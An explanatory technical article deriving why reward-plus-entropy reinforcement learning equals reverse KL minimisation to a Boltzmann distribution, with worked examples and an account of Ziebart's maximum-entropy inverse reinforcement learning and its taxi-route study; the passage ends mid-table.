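# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as reverse KL minimisation

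## Policies, entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for the randomness of its choices, measured by entropy. Several research groups reached this framework from different directions around 2010. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) lists Kalman duality, KL-divergence control and stochastic optimal control among the framework's other names, and cites Brian Ziebart's 2010 work for the maximum-entropy version.

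An agent that maximises reward plus entropy also minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much its behaviour differs from a distribution in which probability grows exponentially with reward. The same mathematics applies to a common way of fine-tuning language models, in which a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Stating these results precisely requires a few definitions from the theory of sequential decisions and from information theory.

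### Decision processes and trajectories

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution P(s₀), a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The horizon T is the number of steps before the process stops. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s.

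*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a toy MDP with a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with some fixed probability and otherwise to the bad one. Action 2 swaps the two probabilities. Both states lead back to the start. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, and every other transition gives 0. We set the probability to 0.8 and the horizon to two steps, so the agent leaves the start once and returns.

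A trajectory τ is one complete sequence of states and actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write its probability as a product over the steps t = 0 to T − 1:

P(τ) = P(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Suppose the policy picks action 1 at the start with probability 0.7 and tosses a fair coin everywhere else. The trajectory "start, action 1, good, action 1, start" then has probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.28. The factors 0.7 and 0.5 come from the policy, and 0.8 and 1 come from the environment. A policy that tosses a fair coin everywhere gives the same trajectory a probability of 0.20. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 because the environment's factors cancel. The agent can therefore compute the ratio without knowing those factors, which it usually doesn't know. For a language model, the state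 is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The environment only appends the token, so all its factors equal 1 once the prompt is given.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted. In the toy MDP, a policy that picks action 1 at the start with probability x has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.6x. This rises linearly with x, so the best policy has x = 1. More generally, with the agent's other choices held fixed, expected reward is a weighted average of the values of the actions available in a state, and it cannot exceed the largest of them. A fully observed MDP therefore always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) takes this standard result as its starting point. Random policies can also be optimal when actions tie,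 but the objective does not favour them.

### Entropy and the Boltzmann distribution

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked for a measure of uncertainty with three properties. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes, it should grow with their number. And if a choice breaks into two successive choices, the measure for the whole should be the weighted sum of the measures for the parts. He proved that, up to the choice of unit, only one formula will do:

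H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) ln p(x)

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and three equally likely outcomes have ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, the maximum for three outcomes.

Shannon's third property splits the entropy of a trajectory into terms, much as the product above splits its probability into factors. In the toy MDP, the agent chooses its first action with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, which gives an entropy of 0.61 nats. The next state adds 0.50 nats whichever action the agent takes, for a total of 1.11. The agent can change the first term by changing its policy, but the second comes from noise in the environment.

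The Boltzmann distribution comes from statistical mechanics, where it gives the probability of finding a physical system in a state of a certain energy. With reward r(x) in the place of negative energy it reads:

p(x) = exp(r(x) / α) / Z, where Z = Σₓ exp(r(x) / α)

Here α is the temperature, a positive number, and Z is the partition function, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose an agent must give one of three answers, A, B or C, with rewards 1.5, 1.5 and 0. At α = 1 the exponentials are 4.48, 4.48 and 1, so Z = 9.96 and the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces C's probability to 0.02, and raising it to 3 increases C's probability to 0.23. Only differences in reward affect the probabilities, so A and B are equally likely at every temperature, and adding 10 to all three rewards would multiply Z by e¹⁰ at α = 1 without changing any probability.

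Z is easy to compute when it is a sum of three exponentials, but if the outcomes are whole trajectories, it has at least one term for every possible action sequence. An agent that chooses between two actions at each of fifty steps has 2⁵⁰ such sequences, about a million billion, which is too many to sum one by one. This matters a good deal when choosing between the two KL divergences.

### The two directions

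KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It has two arguments, and their order matters. Let π be the distribution that one is adjusting (the policy) and p a fixed target:

Reverse KL: KL(π ‖ p) = Σₓ π(x) [ln π(x) − ln p(x)]

Forward KL: KL(p ‖ π) = Σₓ p(x) [ln p(x) − ln π(x)]

Amos (2026) points out in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* that the names refer only to that order. Both divergences are non-negative, and both are zero when the distributions are equal. Otherwise, the two divergences can differ a lot. The table compares the target, the Boltzmann distribution over A, B and C, with a policy that gives answer B almost no probability.

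| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Policy π | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Terms of the reverse KL | 0.607 | −0.038 | 0 | 0.569 |
| Terms of the forward KL | −0.307 | 1.713 | 0 | 1.406 |

The policy hardly ever answers B, although B is as good an answer as A. The term for B dominates the forward KL, which weights it by the target's probability of 0.45, but barely affects the reverse KL, which weights it by the policy's probability of 0.01. At the extreme, a policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of 0.80 nats and an infinite forward KL. Reverse KL becomes infinite when the policy gives some probability to an outcome that the target rules out. A Boltzmann distribution with finite rewards rules nothing out, so over a finite set of answers even a deterministic policy has a finite reverse KL from it.

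If the target is uniform over n outcomes, the reverse KL equals ln n − H(π), so raising a policy's entropy is equivalent to reducing its reverse KL to the uniform distribution. Amos accordingly treats an entropy bonus as a reverse KL with a uniform reference. The policy in the table has an entropy of 0.38 nats, so its reverse KL to uniform is 1.10 − 0.38 = 0.72 nats.

Both divergences are averages, but over different samples. Reverse KL averages over the policy's samples, which the agent produces by acting. For each sampled x, the calculation requires ln π(x), which the agent has, and ln p(x), which for a Boltzmann target is r(x)/α − ln Z. The intractable ln Z is the same for every x, so it shifts the divergence by a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. LMU Munich's *KL for ML*, a set of lecture slides, shows that sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL's gradient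 even when the target is unnormalised. With the policy in the table, each draw of A contributes 0.68 to the average, each draw of B contributes −3.81 and each draw of C contributes nothing. The average over many draws is close to 0.57, although a single draw can be far from that and even negative.

Minimising forward KL requires samples from the target distribution. In supervised learning, the training examples are samples from the distribution the model should match, and minimising forward KL on them is maximum-likelihood training. An agent with a reward function can score any answer it generates, but it has no samples from the target. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that forward KL is tractable if one can sample the target, and reverse KL if one can evaluate it.

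In principle, one can estimate forward KL from the policy's own draws by weighting each by p(x)/π(x), but the table shows why this is fragile. B has a weight of 45 and appears once in a hundred draws on average, so a batch of fifty misses it about 60% of the time. The estimate is then typically negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence. Reverse KL has a milder form of the same problem. Its estimates are sound on average, but a policy that never tries B gets no information about B, and the 2026 introduction warns that this makes it hard for a model to spread into regions it does not already cover.

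### One Gaussian and two peaks

People usually describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering" (a mode is a peak of a distribution). The standard example is fitting a single Gaussian, or bell curve, to a target with two peaks, such as an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3.

Minimising forward KL makes the Gaussian copy the target's overall mean and variance, a result that the University of Edinburgh's *Variational objectives and KL Divergence* derives. The mean is 0. The variance is 10: 1 from the width of each bell curve and 9 from their distance to the centre. So the fitted curve is highest at a point where the target is 45 times less dense than at its peaks, and it puts a quarter of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has about 2%. Minimising reverse KL instead puts the Gaussian on one of the peaks, with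 roughly that peak's mean and variance, and *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) notes that it misses the other entirely. Scoring both candidates in both directions gives these figures, in nats:

| Gaussian | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Narrow: mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.69 | 8.31 |

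The narrow curve's reverse KL of 0.69 is almost exactly ln 2, because leaving out the other peak makes the curve twice as dense as the target wherever the curve has any real mass. A Gaussian at −3 would do equally well, so which peak the optimisation settles on depends on where it starts. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) warns that when the peaks are unequal, gradient descent on the reverse KL may end up on the worse one.

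The labels hold only under conditions that people often leave out. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) specifies one of them, that the peaks are well separated. If the peaks move in to −1.5 and 1.5, the target still has two peaks, but the supposedly mode-seeking reverse KL is now lower for a Gaussian that covers both (about 0.10, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5) than for a narrow one on a single peak (0.53).

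The other condition, that the fitted family must be too simple to match the target, matters more for modern neural networks. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran the two-peak fit twice, first with a Gaussian and then with a flexible distribution that could give any probability to each of many separate outcomes. The Gaussian behaved as the labels predict. The flexible distribution approximated the whole target, including both peaks, whichever direction they minimised. Similarly, in the three-answer example, a policy free to choose any three probabilities brings both divergences to zero at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and gives B as often as A. If such a policy still drops good answers after training has fully converged, the target must be the cause, a possibility directly relevant to mode collapse in language models.

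## Why reward plus entropy is a reverse KL divergence

Consider an agent that makes a single decision. It picks action a with probability π(a), receives the reward r(a), and stops. Its maximum-entropy objective is expected reward plus α times entropy, and p* is the Boltzmann distribution over the same actions, p*(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z. For every policy π,

E_π[r] + αH(π) = α ln Z − α KL(π ‖ p*)

### The proof

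Writing out the left side as a sum over actions gives

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − α Σₐ π(a) ln π(a) = Σₐ π(a) [r(a) − α ln π(a)]

Taking the logarithm of the definition of p* and rearranging gives r(a) = α ln p*(a) + α ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the sum into

Σₐ π(a) [α ln Z + α ln p*(a) − α ln π(a)]

The term α ln Z is the same for every action and the probabilities sum to 1, so it comes out of the sum:

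α ln Z − α Σₐ π(a) [ln π(a) − ln p*(a)] = α ln Z − α KL(π ‖ p*)

Every step here is exact. Z depends on the rewards and the temperature but not on the policy, so any policy change that raises the objective by some amount lowers the reverse KL by that amount divided by α. The direction of the divergence is also fixed, because expected reward, entropy and reverse KL are all averages over the policy's own actions.

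Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give the same derivation for a language model that chooses a whole response to a prompt. They finish with Gibbs' inequality, which states that a KL divergence is never negative. It follows from ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p*(a)/π(a) and averaging over the policy gives −KL(π ‖ p*) ≤ 0. The maximum of the objective is therefore α ln Z, and p* is the only policy that attains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning has more than one optimal policy when actions tie for the highest reward.

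### Three actions with rewards 2, 1 and 0

At α = 1 the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They sum to Z = 11.107, so the target is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and the best score is ln Z = 2.408. The target policy reaches this score with an expected reward of 1.575 and an entropy of 0.832 nats.

The uniform policy has a lower expected reward, 1, and the highest possible entropy, ln 3 = 1.099, for a score of 2.099. The greedy policy, which always takes the first action, gets the full reward of 2 and has no entropy, so it scores 2.000. These scores fall short of the maximum by 0.309 and 0.408, which are the policies' reverse KL divergences from the target. The greedy policy's divergence, for example, is −ln 0.665 = 0.408.

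Under the target policy, the quantity inside the sum, r(a) − α ln π(a), equals 2.408 for all three actions. It is 2 + 0.408 for the first, 1 + 1.408 for the second and 0 + 2.408 for the third. An action with a lower reward has a lower probability, and the resulting increase in −α ln π(a) exactly offsets the lower reward. The agent therefore gains nothing by moving a little probability from one action to another.

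At other temperatures the gap is α times the KL divergence. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding formula for language models, where a reference model supplies a non-uniform starting point. They use it to show that a model trained towards the wrong distribution, even if it fits that distribution perfectly with unlimited data, falls short of the optimum by the coefficient on the KL penalty times the reverse KL between that distribution and the right target.

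### What the temperature does

The table gives the target and the scores for the same three rewards at three temperatures.

| α | Target | Maximum, α ln Z | Uniform policy | Greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000000002 | 2.000 | 1.110 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 2.408 | 2.099 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 12.019 | 11.986 | 2.000 |

The ratio of two actions' probabilities in the target is exp(difference in reward / α). As α falls towards 0, the ratio of a better action's probability to a worse one's grows without limit, so the target approaches the greedy policy, with probability split equally among any actions that tie for best. As α grows, every ratio tends to 1 and the target becomes uniform. With n actions, the target's expected reward is at most α ln n below the best reward, because entropy can't exceed ln n. In the example, this bound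 is 0.11 at α = 0.1, and the actual shortfall is about 0.00005.

Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on the target as dividing the temperature by that constant. For example, rewards of 20, 10 and 0 at α = 1 give the first row of the table again. Levine points out that an explicit temperature adds no generality, because one can always multiply the rewards by 1/α instead. Whether a temperature is high or low therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

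The greedy limit can fail when actions are continuous. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 for exactly 1/2 and 0 for anything else. A single point contributes nothing to the integral that replaces the sum in Z, so the target is uniform however low the temperature, and the agent's expected reward is 0.

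### Sequences of decisions

In a deterministic environment each action leads to exactly one next state. With a fixed starting state, every environment factor in a trajectory's probability equals 1, which leaves only the policy's factors:

P_π(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ)

By Shannon's rule for successive choices, the entropy of this distribution is the expected sum of the entropies of the individual decisions. Let R(τ) be the total reward of the trajectory. An agent that collects reward plus α times entropy at every step then has the objective E[R(τ)] + αH(P_π), which has the same form as the objective for one decision, with whole trajectories in the place of actions. The proof carries over line by line:

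E[R(τ)] + αH(P_π) = α ln Z − α KL(P_π ‖ P*), where P*(τ) = exp(R(τ)/α) / Z

In a deterministic environment, an agent can match P* exactly even though it chooses one action at a time. Any distribution over sequences is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step, and the agent sets all of them. It adds up exp(R(τ)/α) over the trajectories that pass through its current state and picks each action with probability equal to that action's share of the sum. Rewards it has already collected multiply every term by the same factor, which cancels, so the agent needs to know only its current state and how many steps remain. Levine shows that this policy brings the KL divergence to zero. In a random environment, the agent sets only some of the conditional probabilities and generally cannot match P*.

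Suppose the agent first chooses between left and right. Right ends the episode with a reward of 2. Left leads to the three actions above, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. At α = 1, the four trajectories have weights 7.389, 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 18.496. The agent should go left with probability 11.107 / 18.496 = 0.60 and then choose among the three actions with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, as before. Each of the two trajectories with reward 2 then has probability 0.40. The agent goes left more often than right because left leads to three trajectories, and their weights add up to more than the weight of the single trajectory on the right. This holds even though right guarantees the top reward and left earns only 1.575 on average.

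The number of trajectories that lead to each outcome also matters. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri et al., 2024) considers an agent that builds molecules by adding fragments. In its small example, one molecule can be built in two orders and two others in only one. If all three have the same reward, the optimal policy produces them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. It correctly samples the four trajectories with equal probability, but two of them produce the first molecule. The paper corrects this by lowering the reward of trajectories that share an endpoint, here by subtracting α ln 2 from the reward of each of the first molecule's two trajectories. No correction is needed when each outcome has only one trajectory, as in text written token by token from left to right. Even then, the distribution is over exact strings, so an answer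 with many possible wordings receives their combined probability.

The number of trajectories also affects the low-temperature limit. If the reward of 1 behind the left branch were 2, three trajectories would tie for best. As α approached 0, each would get a probability of 1/3, so the agent would go left two-thirds of the time, even though left and right would be equally good first moves. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that in finite problems the limit is always the optimal policy with the smallest long-run penalty. In one state of their three-state example, the limiting policy takes only one of two equally good actions, because that action allows more varied behaviour later. They recover an equal split by computing the action values at a much lower temperature than the one at which the agent acts.

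### When the policy cannot reach the target

The identity holds for every policy, so it also applies when policies are restricted to a class, such as the Gaussians or those a given neural network can represent. The best policy in the class is the one with the smallest reverse KL from the target, and its score is α ln Z minus α times that divergence.

If the agent in the three-action example can use only deterministic policies, it should take the first action, which loses the 0.408 calculated above. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives a general version of this calculation for a target with several non-overlapping components. A model that can copy only one component has a reverse KL of −ln w, where w is that component's weight, so the best choice is the heaviest. With two equal components, the reverse KL is ln 2, as in the two-peak example. If the model can only approximate a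 component, its divergence from that component is added to −ln w. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the lighter component is the better choice if the model's divergence from it is smaller by more than 0.405 nats.

Some restrictions prevent the policy from choosing certain actions. The best policy is then the target with those actions removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. For a model trained on a fixed set of sampled responses, Shu and colleagues calculate the resulting loss as the coefficient times ln(1/m), where m is the target's total probability on that set. More passes over the same samples cannot reduce this loss. In the three-action example, removing the worst action gives a loss of 0.094, while removing the best gives a loss of 1.094.

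Restrictions can also prevent the agent from choosing its policy separately for each situation. Suppose the agent faces rewards of (2, 1, 0) half the time and (0, 1, 2) the other half, but cannot tell which. It must use one policy for both, and the best one is uniform. This policy matches neither target and scores 2.099, compared with the 2.408 the agent could score if it could tell the situations apart. Sharing a neural network's parameters across states has a similar but usually milder effect.

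For sequences, *VAR RL Done Right* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to image generation, splits the divergence between trajectories into a sum over states. Each state contributes the reverse KL between the policy's action probabilities and the ideal ones, weighted by how often the policy visits that state. The paper concludes that if each state has its own separate restriction, the best restricted policy uses the closest permitted distribution in each state. This doesn't hold in general, because the policy also determines which states it visits, and it should visit a state less often if the restrictions make it perform badly there. In the left-or-right example, suppose the agent must act deterministically after going left. It will take the action worth 2, so left and right now each offer one trajectory worth 2. The best policy then chooses each with probability 0.5, which scores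 2.693. Keeping the original 0.60 for left, as the state-by-state rule requires, scores 2.673.

Even when the class contains the target, training may not find it. The objective has a single peak when the probabilities for one decision can be adjusted freely, but agents usually adjust a network's parameters, following gradients estimated from their own samples. With a softmax policy, which exponentiates a score for each action and normalises the results, the gradient for an action's score is π(a) times the difference between r(a) − α ln π(a) and the current objective. In the three-action example, the gradient for the best action is 0.33 at the uniform policy. At a policy that gives the best two actions a probability of 0.0001 each, it is only about 0.001, although that policy is much further from the target. The agent would also need around 10,000 tries to sample the best action once.

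Restricted policy classes add local optima, as with the single Gaussian that settles on the worse of two peaks. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* found that, in small test problems with continuous actions, reverse KL could converge faster than forward KL but sometimes stopped at a suboptimal local minimum. The two directions performed similarly on standard benchmarks, which the paper explains by suggesting that the targets there probably have only one peak. If so, these benchmarks provide little evidence about harder targets.

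### Whether a Boltzmann distribution is the right goal

The proof starts from an objective that already includes entropy, so it shows which distribution that objective favours but not why entropy should be added. In *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026) call maximum entropy a "postulate" of this kind of reinforcement learning. There is an independent argument for the Boltzmann distribution when one is inferring behaviour from known averages, but it does not apply to an agent with a given reward function.

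*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a clearer example than the left-or-right one of how the postulate can go wrong. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks a second number, which earns a reward of 1 if it is between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The best plan is to pick a negative number, then one between −0.1 and 0.1.

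For continuous actions, the entropy of a uniform choice is the logarithm of the interval's width, which is negative when the width is below 1. At α = 1, ignoring a small discount, the good state is worth 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61 and the bad state −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. The Boltzmann policy therefore chooses the bad state about 58% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm, with a Gaussian policy, and it settled in the middle of the wrong half. A single Gaussian can't easily split between the two halves, so a modest preference for the wrong half became almost total. PPO, which they ran for comparison without the maximum-entropy objective, learned the correct choice.

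In this example, a temperature below about 0.87 would make the good state the more valuable one, but no temperature is safe for every problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for problems with continuous actions, adding extra states can make any chosen behaviour optimal under the maximum-entropy objective while leaving the truly best policy unchanged. More training doesn't help, because the optimum itself is wrong. They found the same pattern in a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a path. Soft actor-critic learned the task with simplified physics but failed with realistic physics, where PPO succeeded. Precise control leaves few acceptable actions at critical moments, and the entropy bonus favours states with many such actions. They report that on tasks that tolerate varied actions, the same bonus helps the agent explore and often leads to better results.

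## Ziebart's 2008 model: maximum entropy over paths

Inverse reinforcement learning, also called inverse optimal control, is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour alone. Rudolf Kálmán first posed it in 1964, according to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). The principle of maximum entropy solves a specific problem in this kind of inference, whereas the entropy bonus is a design choice for an agent with a known reward function.

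Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the set of rewards for which an observed policy is optimal, and found that it is large. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. As a heuristic, they proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

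### Matching features

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) found a way to imitate an expert without recovering the true reward. They described each state by a list of features, such as whether a car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights w. The expected total reward of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected total of each feature along a trajectory.

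If the learner's policy has the same feature expectations as the expert's, the expected reward w·μ is the same for both, whatever the weights are. If the feature expectations are only within a distance ε of each other, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε. The expert need not be optimal, but the reward must be linear in the features, or close to it.

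Matching features still leaves many possible policies. Suppose a driver has three routes to work, which cross zero, one and two bridges, and crosses half a bridge per trip on average. If the number of bridges crossed is the only feature, all three rows of this table match the driver's average.

| | No bridge | One bridge | Two bridges | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two routes only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
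| Mixture of optimal policies | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.562 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.901 |

Abbeel and Ng match an expert by mixing policies that are each optimal for some reward. The optimal policy crosses no bridges if the weight on bridges is negative, and two if it is positive. A mixture of these policies never takes the route with one bridge, even if the driver takes it half the time. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives a more extreme case, in which a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match these totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles for 136 miles.

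### The maximum-entropy solution

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among the matching distributions with a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes published in 1957. Of all distributions that agree with the known averages, one should pick the distribution with the highest entropy, because any other expresses preferences that the averages do not imply. They applied this to whole paths, their word for trajectories. Let f(τ) be the feature totals of path τ and f̃ the average totals in the demonstrations. In a deterministic environment, the problem is to

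maximise −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1

The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ to the feature constraints and λ to the other, and add the constraints to the objective:

−Σ P(τ) ln P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives −ln P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0. Solving for P(τ) and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

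P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ))

Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so this is the only maximum. It is the Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1 for an agent whose reward is θ·f(τ). The observer started with no reward function, but the multipliers that enforce the averages act as reward weights. In the bridge example θ is −0.834, so each extra bridge multiplies a route's probability by 0.434.

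Doubling θ has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the weights reflect both the driver's preferences and how consistently the driver acts on them. If the driver had never crossed a bridge in the data, no finite weight would exactly match the average of zero crossings. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation method that tends to keep weights small, which limits how closely the model fits averages from a finite sample.

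The principle determines a single distribution over paths, but not always a single reward function. If every route passed exactly one toll booth, the weight on toll booths could take any value without changing the probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch describe all the rewards that lead an entropy-regularised agent to a given policy in a given environment. To narrow them down, an observer needs more varied evidence, such as the same agent's behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

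### Fitting the weights: forward and reverse KL

The maximum-entropy weights are also the maximum-likelihood weights, the ones that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ), and its gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts the model expects. In the bridge example, a weight of zero gives the three routes equal probability, so the model expects one bridge per trip. The observed average is 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the weight until the two averages match, which happens at a weight of −0.834. In a deterministic environment the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

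As in supervised learning, maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL from the demonstrations to the model:

KL(P_data ‖ P_θ) = −H(P_data) − E_data[ln P_θ(τ)]

The first term does not depend on θ, and the second is the negative of the average log-likelihood. Suppose the driver took each of the first two routes half the time. The smallest forward KL the model can reach is then 0.208 nats rather than zero, because a single weight cannot reproduce all three probabilities. The fitted model gives 12% of its probability to the route the driver never took.

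The gradient also requires the model's expected feature counts, which depend on how an agent with the current weights would behave. Finding that behaviour means solving the reverse KL problem from the single-agent case, where the best policy for a fixed θ minimises KL(P_π ‖ P_θ). When θ = −0.834, a policy that always avoids bridges has a reverse KL of 0.484 nats.

Inverse optimal control therefore uses forward KL to fit the reward weights to the driver's paths and reverse KL to find the policy for those weights. If an approximate policy misses some of the paths in its target distribution, its feature counts are wrong, and so is the gradient used to fit the weights.

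### The backward and forward passes

For a road network, the 2008 algorithm avoids listing every path. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* gives the version for a known destination, which in terms of rewards works as follows:

1. Set Z = 1 at the destination and Z = 0 everywhere else.
2. In the backward pass, repeatedly replace Z(s) at every other state with Σₐ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′), where r(s, a) is the reward for action a under the current weights and s′ is the state it leads to. After N rounds, Z(s) is the total weight of all paths from s to the destination with at most N steps.
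3. Take each action with probability exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s).
4. In the forward pass, start at the origin with probability 1 and follow these action probabilities to find how often the agent should use each road. Multiplying by each road's features and summing gives the expected feature counts.

Each round visits every road once, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the network and the number of rounds. The whole calculation has to run again whenever the weights change.

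Loops create infinitely many paths, and Ziebart and colleagues note that the paths' total weight, Z, can diverge even when every reward is negative. For example, if every junction offered two ways to keep driving, the number of paths would double at each step, and Z would diverge unless the reward for each road were below −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. The Google Maps researchers encountered this problem in practice, with large spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero.

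### Three paths with equal rewards

The 2008 paper illustrates the model with three paths from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 share a road out of A and then split at a junction, while path 3 leaves A separately. All three have the same total reward. Suppose this total is −2, and the road that paths 1 and 2 share has a reward of −1.

The backward pass gives the junction Z = e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ = 0.736. At A, the shared road has weight e⁻¹ × 0.736 = 0.271 and path 3 has weight e⁻² = 0.135. The agent therefore takes the shared road with probability 2/3 and each branch at the junction with probability 1/2, so each path has probability 1/3.

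The paper compares this with a model from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the reward of the best path that starts with that action. At A, both actions have a best path worth −2, so each gets 50%. Paths 1 and 2 share a road out of A, so they split its 50% and get 25% each. On the return trip, if all three paths leave B by separate roads, the model gives each path one third.

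The action-based model normalises over the options at each junction rather than over all paths, so it can make the best path less likely than a worse one. If path 1 had a cost of 1.9 instead of 2, the action-based model would give it only 28%, against 48% for path 3. The maximum-entropy model would give path 1 36% and the other two 32% each.

Equal probabilities are not always more realistic, however. Suppose paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass. A driver may well think of them as one route and choose it half the time, which gives these two paths 25% each and the third path 50%. Transport researchers call this the overlapping-paths problem. They independently developed their own version of the maximum-entropy model, the recursive logit. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, describe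 the two models as equivalent.

In the recursive logit, travellers always choose the best option, but each road's value to them includes a random term that the observer cannot see. If these terms are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the path probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form. Independence is doubtful for overlapping routes, because travellers' unobserved reasons for liking one often apply to the other. Transport researchers have several remedies. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020), for example, adds a penalty that depends on the choices available at each junction along a route. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) recommends that studies of travel behaviour specify which kind of correlation they model and test their model against one that assumes independence.

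### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 transitions between them. They fitted the GPS traces to the network, divided them into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and kept 7,403 for testing.

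They described each road by its type, speed and number of lanes, and each transition by its turn, for a total of 22 features. To save time and limit loops, they considered only a class of reasonably good paths. Each model predicted a trip's route from its origin and destination. The table shows the average share of distance on which the prediction matched the real route, the share of trips with at least a 90% match, and the average log-probability of the real route.

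| Model | Distance matched | Trips with 90% match | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
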